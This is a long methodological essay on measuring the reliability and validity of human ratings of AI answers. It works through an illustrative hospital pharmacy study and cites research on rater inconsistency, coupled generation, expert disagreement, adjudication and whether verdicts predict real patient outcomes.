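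It would be wrong to conclude that the model caused the other 14 changes, because both causes can affect the same pair and may cancel out. Variances can be subtracted, though. Score helped as +1, neutral as 0 and harmed as −1, and take half the average squared difference between the first and second scores. Suppose all 20 changes on the original pairs were by one step, while the 34 changes on the new pairs included three reversals, each of which counts as 4 when squared:

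same answers: 20 / (2 × 100) = 0.10
new answers: (31 + 3 × 4) / (2 × 100) = 0.215
difference: 0.115

The model's answers account for 0.115 of the variance. Nearly half of what looked like an unstable model was the pharmacist's own inconsistency.

Another check is to include pairs in which both answers come from the same arm. Anand (2026) used a similar check in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of how finely AI judges can tell systems apart. For twelve systems, Anand drew extra sets of answers under identical settings, so the true difference between two sets from the same system was zero. The most common test procedure wrongly declared a difference in 2.5% of these comparisons. The pharmacy could mix in 20 pairs of baseline answers. If a pharmacist reported a material difference in eight of them, the director would know that many helped and harmed verdicts could arise even if the instruction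 had no effect.

### How consistent raters are with themselves

Few studies of AI outputs measure intra-rater disagreement in people. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, point out that measuring it is standard practice in essay grading, physical therapy and clinical diagnostics, but they found no such data for the human ratings in existing text-generation benchmarks. They ask researchers to collect it in future studies.

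In their own experiments, they ran three AI judges three times each on the same material with the same settings. In one task, the judge read two conversations and chose the better model or declared a tie. Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. These are older open-weight models, so current judges may be more consistent.

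Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried switching off the random draws. On a test of whether summaries matched their source, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with an average single run. The drop is no larger than the usual spread between runs, so it is weak evidence that switching off the draws reduces accuracy, but it did not improve accuracy either. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Without random draws, the model that the pharmacy is testing may repeat one answer every time, but that answer could be unusually bad, and wards that use the normal settings would see other answers.

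*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) provides a little evidence about how consistently people rate the same item twice. Eight annotators from a university community rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and each saw three pairs a second time with left and right swapped. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases and never changed it by more than one point. With so few repeats, the 95% interval for the share of identical ratings is about 47% to 82%. As few as 12 other items separated a repeat from its original, so some annotators may have remembered their first rating, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

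In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), annotators twice scored how much each section of 50 research papers contributed to the work. Their scores from the two rounds had an average rank correlation of 0.89. An AI annotator was more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Neither study tested practitioners choosing between two answers, so there is no good real figure to replace the invented 20% for the pharmacist.

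### How precise the average verdict is

With helped as +1 and harmed as −1, the mean verdict is simply the net score, +0.34. Suppose there are n probes, g generations per probe in each arm and r raters, and every rater scores everything. The variance of the mean is

probe/n + generation/(n × g) + rater/r + residual/(n × g × r)

The probe component is how much the instruction's effect differs between questions. The generation component is how much it differs between fresh answers to the same question. The rater component is how much pharmacists differ in how strongly they favour the instruction overall. The residual covers the rest, including each rater's inconsistency.

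The approach comes from generalisability theory, a method from educational measurement. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to writing tests and treats both tasks and raters as samples from larger groups. Researchers estimate the variance components from a first round of scoring, then calculate how many tasks and raters they need.

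The pharmacy can estimate most of the variance components from data it already has. The covariance between the two pharmacists' scores on the same pairs is about 0.285, which reflects what both of them reacted to in the questions and answers. The remaining variance in their scores, about 0.24, is the residual. If fresh answers account for 0.115 of the 0.285, as calculated above, the questions account for about 0.17. The rater component of 0.01, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.1 in pharmacists' long-run averages, is an assumption, because two pharmacists are too few to estimate how much pharmacists differ in general.

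For 100 probes, one generation and two raters, the variance is

0.17/100 + 0.115/100 + 0.01/2 + 0.24/200 = 0.00905

and the standard error is the square root, 0.095. The 95% interval around +0.34 runs from about 0.15 to 0.53, and it should really be wider because there are only two raters. The instruction still looks beneficial on average, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Treating the 200 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of 0.051. Resampling the questions but not the raters, a common way to calculate an interval, would give about 0.064, which is too small by a factor of 1.5. Anand found that resampling only the questions made intervals for AI judges too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

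### More questions, more answers or more raters

The table compares ways to improve the first design. The middle three designs each need 600 verdicts.

| Probes | Generations | Raters | Verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 200 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 600 | 0.087 |
| 300 | 1 | 2 | 600 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 600 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 1 | 10, with 20 pairs each | 200 | 0.071 |

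Two extra answers per question help least, because averaging over 100 questions has already removed most of the random variation between answers. Adding new questions is always at least as good as adding new answers to old ones, since each new question also brings a new answer. But with only two raters, the standard error can't fall below √(0.01/2), or about 0.071, however many questions or answers are added.

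Anand found the same kind of limit for AI judges. Nine judges each scored 42 combinations of model and prompt three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. On questions from MT-Bench, a public test, a single judge could not reach the conventional reliability threshold of 0.8, however many questions it scored. When only the six current models were used as judges, five were needed to reach 0.8 on 30 questions.

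The last row shows the panel of ten colleagues suggested earlier, with two of them scoring each pair. It needs no more verdicts than the original study and is almost as precise as having six pharmacists score all 100. But any two pharmacists will score few of the same pairs, so the pharmacy learns less about which of them disagree.

The advantage of raters over generations depends on the components. Multiplying the number of generations by some factor reduces the error more than multiplying the raters by the same factor when

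generation/(n × g) > rater/r

If a study starts with one generation and two raters, this would be true with fewer than 23 probes. With 100 probes, it would be true if the rater component were below 0.0023 instead of 0.01, meaning that pharmacists would hardly differ in their overall leaning. That can happen. When Anand had four AI judges choose between pairs instead of giving scores, they differed so little in which systems they favoured that one judge was enough.

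The order also reverses when the pharmacy wants to know about one particular question. For the warfarin probe alone, the probe component drops out and n is 1. The standard error is then 0.29 with three generations and two raters, and 0.40 with one generation and six raters. A director who wants to know whether the instruction is safe for warfarin questions therefore needs more answers to those questions, but needs more pharmacists to decide whether to adopt it throughout the hospital.

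The formula slightly overstates the benefit of extra generations. Based on the rescored pairs, 0.10 of the 0.24 residual comes from the pharmacist's inconsistency. If the other 0.14 is a lasting difference of opinion about particular questions, new answers to those questions won't average it out, and the standard error with three generations would be 0.089 instead of 0.087.

If each pharmacist scored every original pair twice, the standard error of the average would fall even less, from 0.095 to 0.094. Anand's calculations also favoured a single run per judge at every budget examined. Rescoring is meant to measure inconsistency, which requires only a sample of pairs. If the true rate of changed verdicts were 20%, ten repeats would estimate it with a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and fifty would reduce that error to about 6.

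### Studies with several answers per question

Few studies have practitioners score several outputs for the same probe. GDPval is a large one, with three outputs from each model for every task. Most of the others are small medical tests of ChatGPT, and they measure consistency in different ways.

*ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome* has the most direct comparison. ChatGPT answered 16 questions about the condition on 27 November 2025 and again on 1 December, and 14 of the new answers (87.5%, 95% interval about 64% to 97%) received the same final accuracy rating as the old ones. In *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication*, ChatGPT answered 30 questions repeatedly, and the intraclass correlations between repeats were 0.89 for accuracy, 0.90 for completeness and 0.86 for readability.

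Other studies judged whether repeated answers were consistent but did not compare separate scores for each. In *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Standalone Tool for Patient Education*, all three answers were consistent for 41 of 44 questions about chronic lung disease. Answers to the other three questions left out important clinical information or differed in focus. Two physicians scored the answers for accuracy and disagreed on 12 of the 44, which suggests that the reviewer mattered more than which answer the model happened to give. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, since answers can be broadly consistent and still deserve different scores. An expert panel in *Evaluation of the accuracy of ChatGPT in answering asthma-related questions* considered more than 85% of repeated answers consistent.

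*Evaluating the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Safety of ChatGPT for Caregivers* used text-comparison software to measure how similar ChatGPT's repeated answers were. On the more favourable of two measures, their average similarity was 0.92 out of 1. Such a score is a poor guide to whether repeated answers would receive the same verdict, because two answers that differ only in a tenfold dosing error are almost identical as texts.

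These results are also for single answers, but a blind pair contains two. If each answer's rating stays the same 87.5% of the time, independently of the other's, both ratings will stay the same in only about 77% of pairs. A change in either rating could change the verdict, though it may not.

Many studies still rely on one answer per prompt. In *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, clinicians rated 305 answers about bacterial vaginosis, one from each chatbot for each prompt. They agreed closely, with coefficients of about 0.88 on all four qualities, but their agreement can't show whether another set of answers would have scored the same. The study openly describes its data as a snapshot. Research that uses AI judges is less often this open. Anand examined 227 papers that used AI judges to compare systems and found that only about 20% said whether they had run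 the evaluation more than once.

### Giving both arms the same random draws

An evaluator can use the same random numbers to generate both arms' answers instead of averaging over more answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called coupled generation. To choose each token, the software adds a random number to the logarithm of each possible token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Both models receive the same random numbers, so they pick the same token wherever they assign the same probabilities. Coupling changes how the two models' answers are paired, but each model's answers vary as much as before.

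Coupling matters for the harmed rate. Take again the instruction that raises the chance of a recommended clotting test from 80% to 90%. With coupled draws, in the simple case where an answer either includes the test or doesn't, 80% of draws lead both arms to recommend it, 10% lead only the instructed arm to do so, and 10% lead neither:

| | Helped | Neutral | Harmed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
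| Independent draws | 18% | 74% | 8% | 10 points |
| Coupled draws | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10 points |

The net gain is the same, but the harmed verdicts disappear. They arose only because the baseline arm sometimes produced the better answer by chance. A director would be wrong to blame the instruction for the 8%. Part of the 15% harmed in the illustrative study could also be due to chance, which is another reason to examine those answers before rejecting the instruction.

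Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two small Llama models on multiple-choice computer science questions and found that coupled draws needed 40% fewer samples than independent draws for the same precision. For very similar models, the reduction reached 75%. They also had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers to 500 questions from Chatbot Arena. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first under independent draws, but the original alone came first under coupled draws. With three or more models, coupling can change the ranking even with unlimited data.

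The method requires access to the token probabilities, which providers of commercial models may not share. The models must also have the same token vocabulary, and coupling has almost no effect when the models are very different. The pharmacy's arms share a model and therefore a vocabulary, but the experiments compared different models or compressed versions of one model. If an instruction changes the wording from the first sentence, the shared draws might align little of the text. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also did not test the method with human judges. Even removing the generation component completely would lower the standard error of the pharmacy's average only from 0.095 to 0.089.

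### Picking the best of several answers

Generating extra answers biases a comparison if someone chooses among them. Suppose both arms recommend the clotting test in 80% of answers, so the instruction has no effect. The person who wrote the instruction generates three answers in the instructed arm, submits the best one and pairs it with a single baseline answer. The chance that at least one of the three recommends the test is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The study will then show about 20% of pairs as helped and less than 1% as harmed.

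Choosing the best of three answers in both arms would keep the comparison fair but overstate the quality of the answers the wards receive, unless the finished product also generates three answers and picks one. In that case, the evaluation should pick answers the way the product does, because a pharmacist with time to compare all three may choose better than the software.

To look for rare dangers, the organisers should generate many answers and inspect all of them. If 5% of the answers to a question contain a dangerous error, the chance of seeing it at least once is 5% with one answer and about 40% with ten. It takes 59 answers to reach 95%. A pharmacist could check each answer individually for danger, which is quicker than comparing pairs.

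### When the model itself changes

A provider can update a model without changing its name, or withdraw it. An answer the pharmacy collects next month may therefore come from a different model, and the change will look like ordinary variation between answers from the same model.

Kozachek and Srivastava repeated 150 of their runs, 15 for each of the ten models, with the same instruction, records and random seeds. Fixed rules classified the results, so rater inconsistency could not affect them. The models' ranking by how often they produced something correlated at 0.85 with the original ranking, and nine of the ten kept their most frequent type of outcome. But the provider no longer offered Claude Sonnet 4, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced it. After this change, the share of runs with a file that contradicted the records rose from 13% to 40%. Anyone unaware of it would have thought the model's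 behaviour very unstable.

Llama 3.1 8B changed a good deal without any such replacement, producing output in 8 of 15 runs the first time and in all 15 the second. For any one model, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 100 repeats, but one such gap among ten models is less surprising. This happened even though the seeds were reused, so the pharmacy can't rely on a seed to reproduce an answer from a hosted model.

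Sometimes a repeated request produces no new answer. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the AI judges had stored earlier replies, and at first it returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeats. The judges looked perfectly consistent until Anand noticed that the response codes were identical. The pharmacy could make the same mistake by counting one stored answer as three generations.

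The pharmacy should generate both arms' answers in the same period, so that an update is less likely to affect only one arm. It should also record the exact model version, the time and the response code for each answer. Published work often leaves out the version. In Anand's sample, 39% of papers gave a fixed version of the AI judge by an automated count, but a person who checked 30 of the papers by a looser standard found that 73% did.

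A version label helps only if the provider changes it with every update. The pharmacy can test for an unannounced change by pairing old baseline answers with new ones to the same questions and mixing these pairs in with the others. If the model hasn't changed, the pharmacist should prefer the new answer in about half of the pairs where they see a material difference. If they prefer it in 28 of 40 such pairs, the result is about 2.5 standard errors above half, and the pharmacy should run both arms again before relying on the old verdicts.

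## Whether expert disagreement is error or a real difference

When the two pharmacists give different verdicts on 36 of the 100 pairs, it is natural to think that somebody got those pairs wrong. The argument has two premises:

1. Both pharmacists saw the same two answers.
2. A pair of answers has one right verdict.

When two pharmacists disagree about a pair of answers, at least one of them is wrong if they are judging the same thing and only one verdict is defensible. Some pairs meet both conditions. If two answers differ only in that one contains a tenfold dosing error, a pharmacist who marks "no material difference" has made a mistake. But two pharmacists can read the same words with different patients in mind, and then they are judging different things. Some pairs may also have two verdicts that a competent pharmacist could defend.

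The director needs to know whether a disagreement is an error or a real difference of opinion, because an error is a reason to correct the data, while a real difference is information about how pharmacists will receive the answers.

### Four sources of disagreement

The simplest source of disagreement is a slip, such as skipping a line or clicking A instead of B. A slip is unlikely to recur, so showing the expert the same pair some weeks later will usually expose it. A false belief, such as an outdated rule that a pharmacist once learned, will produce the same error both times, so the organisers can only catch it by asking for reasons and checking them against a current reference.

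Experts may also disagree because the question leaves out a detail, such as whether the ward would order a clotting test anyway. Organisers could test for this by adding the detail to a random half of the disputed pairs, repeating the other half unchanged, and comparing how much the verdicts converge. They need the unchanged half as a control because pairs chosen for their disagreement will show more agreement the second time even without the added detail, as some of the slips disappear.

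Pharmacists from different professional schools may have learned different rules. For example, one cuts the warfarin dose before the patient starts fluconazole, while another keeps the dose the same and tests clotting early. This kind of disagreement recurs in the same direction on similar questions, and the raters' written reasons cite a principle. The organisers need more raters to confirm it. If pharmacists with the same training agree with each other, the training is probably the cause. If they don't, the cause may be personal habit. The organisers can't wait for research that might eventually show one school is wrong.

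Finally, two raters can agree on every fact but weigh risk against usefulness differently. Suppose both pharmacists believe that referring 500 such patients to a clinic prevents one serious bleed and delays each patient's treatment by three hours, or 1,500 hours in total. A pharmacist who would accept up to 2,000 hours of delay to prevent one bleed will say the referral helped, and one who would accept only 1,000 will say it harmed. To detect this, the organisers can ask raters separately for their estimates and for how much delay they would accept to prevent a bleed. If only the second answers differ, more evidence about warfarin won't resolve the disagreement, and the hospital has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

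A defender of the argument can repair its second premise by writing into the question everything the verdict depends on, including who is asking and how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one bleed. That fuller question may well have one right verdict. But the pharmacists answered a different question, so their disagreement doesn't show that either of them was wrong.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

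Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, examined how much experts disagree and why. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations or compulsions, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. Three certified psychiatrists, who did not know which model had written each response, scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, giving 8,640 ratings. The psychiatrists used the same detailed rubric and had practised with it together for 90 minutes.

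The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.087, for whether a response made the limits of an AI clear, to 0.295, for active listening. Averaging the scores of all three psychiatrists raised the range only to 0.223 to 0.556.

Jafari and colleagues found the most disagreement on responses that might reinforce hallucinations, although they say it was greatest on suicide and self-harm. The average deviation was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. ADHD had the lowest figure, 0.461. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256), but it is small on a five-point scale.

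The disagreement had a clear direction. Across all factors, one psychiatrist, Expert A, scored higher than Expert C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On the limits of AI, which the rubric calls "boundaries", Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2.

In interviews afterwards, Expert C said a response earned a high grade only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The three psychiatrists also described different priorities. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, Expert B asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying coherent but incompatible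 clinical philosophies, and that an average of their scores represents none of them.

They also doubt that a discussion or an adjudicator could have resolved the disagreement. Adjudication assumes there is a right answer, but as Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." To agree, one of the psychiatrists would have had to give up a defensible view. The psychiatrists had already trained together, and longer training might only have taught them to conform.

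The explanation fits the boundaries scores well, but those scores also suggest a simpler remedy. The rubric combined a factual question, whether the response said it came from an AI, with a policy question, whether it should have. All three psychiatrists could probably have agreed on the first, and whoever runs the service could settle the second without anyone having to change their philosophy.

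The harm scores are weaker evidence. Jafari and colleagues say that Expert C also gave the highest harm scores, averaging 4.73 for severity, and take this as a sign of a consistently strict outlook. But they describe the scales in two conflicting ways. In their methods, 5 is the best score on every factor, which would mean that Expert C saw the least harm. In their results, a higher harm score means more harm, which would put the average response close to the maximum.

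The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it also can't distinguish the influence of a school of thought from one person's habits. The researchers chose the three partly because they differed in specialty and orientation, and all three had trained in the United States. Each scored every response only once, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement would have disappeared on a second reading. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

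The figures also can't be applied to blind pairs. The psychiatrists scored single responses, so differences in strictness lowered their agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203 on boundaries, but strictness alone can produce a negative value, so this doesn't show that they ranked the responses in opposite orders. If one rater always gives a 4 and another always gives a 2, their scores for the same response always differ, while two scores drawn at random from the whole set differ only about half the time. In a blind pair, two responses without the reminder would both fail Expert C's standard, which would give Expert C no reason to prefer either.

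Clinicians can agree more closely than the psychiatrists did. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated diagnoses and prescriptions, and the reliability of their averaged scores was between 0.748 and 0.940. That corresponds to roughly 0.37 to 0.76 for a single rater, which is higher than any of the psychiatrists' eight figures. The experts agreed most about diagnoses, perhaps because judging a diagnosis depends less on the rater's outlook than judging the tone of a reply to someone in distress.

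### Supplying the missing context

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how much disagreement comes from questions that omit relevant details. They give the example of someone who asks whether coffee is good for them without mentioning high blood pressure or pregnancy. Of the 3,580 queries they examined from five widely used tests, 76% were open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete.

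They then had a model invent context for such queries as follow-up questions and answers, such as how many servings of pumpkin pie the user needs. People and AI judges compared answers from three pairs of models to 1,881 queries, with and without this context. The judges' agreement rose by 3 to 10 percentage points when they saw the context. Their reasons were also less about style and more about whether an answer was correct and met the user's needs.

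Context could also reverse which of two models won. In the example Malaviya and colleagues give, the models saw the context too and wrote new answers to fit it, so the reversal may reflect better answers from one model as much as better-informed judges. For the pharmacy, a ranking based on questions without context may not hold for doctors who describe their patients fully.

A gain of 3 to 10 points also leaves a lot of disagreement unexplained. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a similar result for a medical test set in which physicians mark whether an AI answer meets each criterion on a list. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. If physicians disagreed on 20% of clear cases, they would disagree on about 39% of unclear ones. Cases that were ambiguous for medical reasons showed no increase.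 But missing context explained only about 3% of the variance, and knowing which physician gave the mark explained only 2.4%. Those physicians don't seem to have had consistent leanings as strong as the psychiatrists'.

### When several verdicts are right

More context can't help a rater who knows everything relevant and still finds two verdicts reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It contradicts the second premise, and it can occur within one person. Suppose both pharmacists think "helped" and "neutral" are equally fair verdicts on the warfarin pair. The form accepts only one, so if the first pharmacist ticks "helped" and the second ticks "neutral", the organisers record a disagreement even though the two hold the same opinion.

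We can't tell from the recorded verdicts whether expert disagreement is error or a real difference. If 60% of a large panel choose "helped" and 40% choose "neutral", the panel may contain two groups with firm and opposite views. Or everyone may accept both verdicts and lean slightly towards "helped". Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover raters' real opinions from single choices only if the form has a separate option for every combination of verdicts a rater might accept.

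When raters choose between a win and a loss, one clearly defined "tie" option covers the case where either verdict is reasonable. The pharmacy's "neutral" can't cover that case because it already means that the difference is immaterial. Three verdicts can form seven combinations, so letting the pharmacists tick every verdict they consider reasonable would be easier than adding an option for each combination. This takes more thought per pair, but the organisers could limit it to a sample.

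Guerdan and colleagues also show that single choices can mislead people who select AI judges. In one toxicity-rating task, the judge that agreed best with people's single choices was 30% less consistent with their decisions than the actual best judge, which the usual method had ranked second from last. But the human data contained only single choices, so the researchers had to assume which other ratings people would have accepted. The result illustrates a possible error but doesn't show how common such errors are.

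### What each remedy discards

Most studies want one verdict per pair in the end, and each way of getting it throws something away.

| Remedy | Suits | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Independent slips | The minority's view and its size |
| Senior adjudicator | Gaps in a rater's knowledge | The raters' own views, in favour of one person's |
| Discussion | Misreadings and unknown facts | The independence of the verdicts |
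| Full distribution | Real differences of opinion | The single verdict |
| Keeping only agreed pairs | Building a test with clear answers | The disputed cases |

A majority vote is easy to run, and *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) calls it a strong baseline but warns that it can hide valid minority views. Whether it does depends on why people disagree. Suppose 30% of pharmacists would call a pair harmed and the rest would call it neutral. A majority of three randomly chosen pharmacists will say "harmed" 22% of the time, and a majority of nine only 10% of the time. The larger panel is wrong less often if the 30% are making mistakes, but it is also more likely to outvote them if they have a good reason for their verdict.

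A senior adjudicator can examine the evidence behind a disagreement instead of counting votes. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist saw both annotators' answers and evidence side by side, and could adopt one answer or write another. The haematologist also recorded whether each disagreement would have changed a clinical decision, which the final answer alone would not show. The evaluation excluded pairs on which the haematologist abstained, so the hardest ones may be missing.

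The adjudicator's verdict is still one person's opinion. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), on errors in AI-written medical text, notes that most projects adjudicate once and treat the result as final. Its first-pass annotators mostly found no error, while the medical experts and fact-checkers who adjudicated mostly found one. The groups saw different subsets, so the difference in their results doesn't prove that they had different standards. Only a second adjudicator can show whether someone else would make the same decisions as the first.

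An AI adjudicator has the same problem. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests judgements of how urgently a patient needs care, showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings for cases on which they disagreed. In 165 cases one rating had the most support, and the model chose a different one in 77. The model was clearly doing more than counting votes, but this doesn't show that its choices were better than the physicians'.

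Publishing the full distribution avoids having to pick one verdict as correct, and the distribution can still support a decision. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, had to choose between two filters for a company's question-answering tool. They took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had flagged and asked 80 people whether each called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was low (alpha = 0.21), but the responses to most questions leaned towards yes, so they chose the stricter filter. A distribution mixes slips with opinions, however, so the organisers should remove the slips they can identify before publishing it.

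### Discussion and filtering in TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) combined discussion with a strict filter. The benchmark, from the AI company Anthropic, tests whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. For each question, four of the researchers scored the three proposals alone, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

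Two people who have just talked will often agree out of politeness. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair that had not taken part in the conversation:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Chance is 50%, so discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgements, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. That rise was nine points, with a standard error of at least 8, so it could be luck. If the rise is real, discussion may have shown researchers which of their judgements deserved confidence instead of bringing the group to one view. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, no better than the 59% before discussion.

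The recorded conversations also give the most direct answer to the question of error. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- One researcher had misread the proposal in 17%, and one didn't know of relevant earlier work in 9%.
- The text was confusing in 6%, and it was unclear how well the proposal answered the question in 5%.
- Researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, in 23%.
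- They weighed importance, practicality and novelty differently in 21%.

The remaining 19% had other causes. About a quarter of the disagreements were mistakes or gaps in knowledge that a conversation could correct. At least 44% were not, though later experiments might prove one researcher wrong in the cases about facts. These shares depend on how the AI model sorted the disagreements and on what researchers were willing to admit to a colleague.

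To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen label 77% of the time. Applying the limit in different ways would have given agreement of between 70% and 82%.

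Besides discarding pairs, the filter excluded four of the ten researchers entirely. Three others supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of those three supplied 38. A model that scores high on TASTE has therefore matched the taste of a few confident people, whose confidence may depend on temperament as well as knowledge.

### Why the agreed pairs may be the easy ones

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about those in between. Keeping only items that experts agree on therefore tends to remove the borderline cases, where an evaluator would most like help. TASTE does this deliberately by using a two-point gap to select pairs that differ widely in quality, at least in the view of the researcher who scored them.

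Pairs that are easy for experts aren't always easy for models. Claude Fable 5, the best model on TASTE, matched the label on 64% of the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' comparisons supported it and on 56% of the 16 where most opposed it. With so few opposed pairs, that difference could be chance. Kimi K3 scored almost the same on both groups.

High agreement can also come from raters following a rule they don't believe. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at UCLA defined television violence in such detail that their raters agreed closely. The rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result that few viewers would accept.

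In the illustrative study, keeping only the 64 agreed pairs would change the result in the instruction's favour:

| | Helped | Neutral | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 pairs | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| The 64 agreed pairs | 56% | 31% | 12.5% |
| The 36 disputed pairs | 36% | 44% | 19% |

The filter would discard 14 of the 30 harmed verdicts but only 26 of the 98 helped ones. The pharmacy can use the agreed pairs as clear examples when it trains new raters, but it should count the disputed pairs in the result and check them first for answers that might do harm.

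## Whether the verdicts track real benefit and harm

Two pharmacists could agree on all 100 pairs while the patients did no better. The case for adopting the instruction rests on an inference: pharmacists say the instructed answers helped, so patients will do better if the wards receive them. Four things have to go right for that to follow:

1. The rater notices what matters most in the answer.
2. The rater judges it for the right user and patient.
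3. Whoever receives it acts on it.
4. The act changes what happens to the patient.

A verdict can differ from the answer's real effect on the patient in several ways. A fluent answer may give the wrong date for a clotting test, and the pharmacist scoring it may miss the error. The pharmacist may also approve advice that suits most adults but not this patient, who has kidney disease. A junior doctor may read only the first line of a sound answer. Or the doctor may follow the answer and order an extra test that comes back normal, in which case the patient would have been fine without it.

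The losses multiply. Suppose the instruction goes into use for 1,000 ward questions and 490 of the answers would earn a helped verdict. If the pharmacists are right about 80% of these, the wards act on 60% of the better answers, and acting on one changes the patient's outcome 5% of the time, the number of patients who benefit is

490 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.05 ≈ 12

The same calculation applies to the 150 answers that would earn a harmed verdict. If acting on a worse answer is three times as likely to change the outcome, about 11 patients end up worse off (150 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.15). The net benefit would then be about one patient in a thousand, even though 49% of the verdicts would be "helped" and only 15% "harmed".

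### Weaknesses that appear only in use

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well experts' opinions of a text hold up once someone acts on it. The texts were research ideas about language models, some written by human experts and some by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas blind. The ideas were then randomly assigned to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out and writing short papers. Finally, 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

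| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, before execution | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Overall, after execution | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Effectiveness, before execution | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, after execution | 4.1 | 4.8 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas before anyone had tried them, but lower afterwards. With only 43 projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is unlikely to be chance. For most qualities, an idea's first score also only weakly predicted its second. Si and colleagues conclude that the first reviewers had overlooked weaknesses that the experiments revealed.

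The researchers who carried out AI ideas spent about 19 fewer hours on them, although reviewers found both groups' code equally good and about equally faithful to the original ideas. The later scores are still expert opinion, but those reviewers could see results. A pharmacist who reads an answer about warfarin has no results to look at, like the first reviewers.

### Advice for the right user

A plan for getting in shape may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner but endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. In *Safe for Whom?* (2026), Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured how much such circumstances change a safety score. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro health and finance questions. An evaluator scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without information about the user and then with a user's profile.

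The evaluator was OpenAI's o3 model, and nobody checked its scores against those of human experts. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote the profiles. The scores below are averages across the three models.

| What the evaluator knew | Health answers | Finance answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| User with low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
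| User with medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| User with high vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

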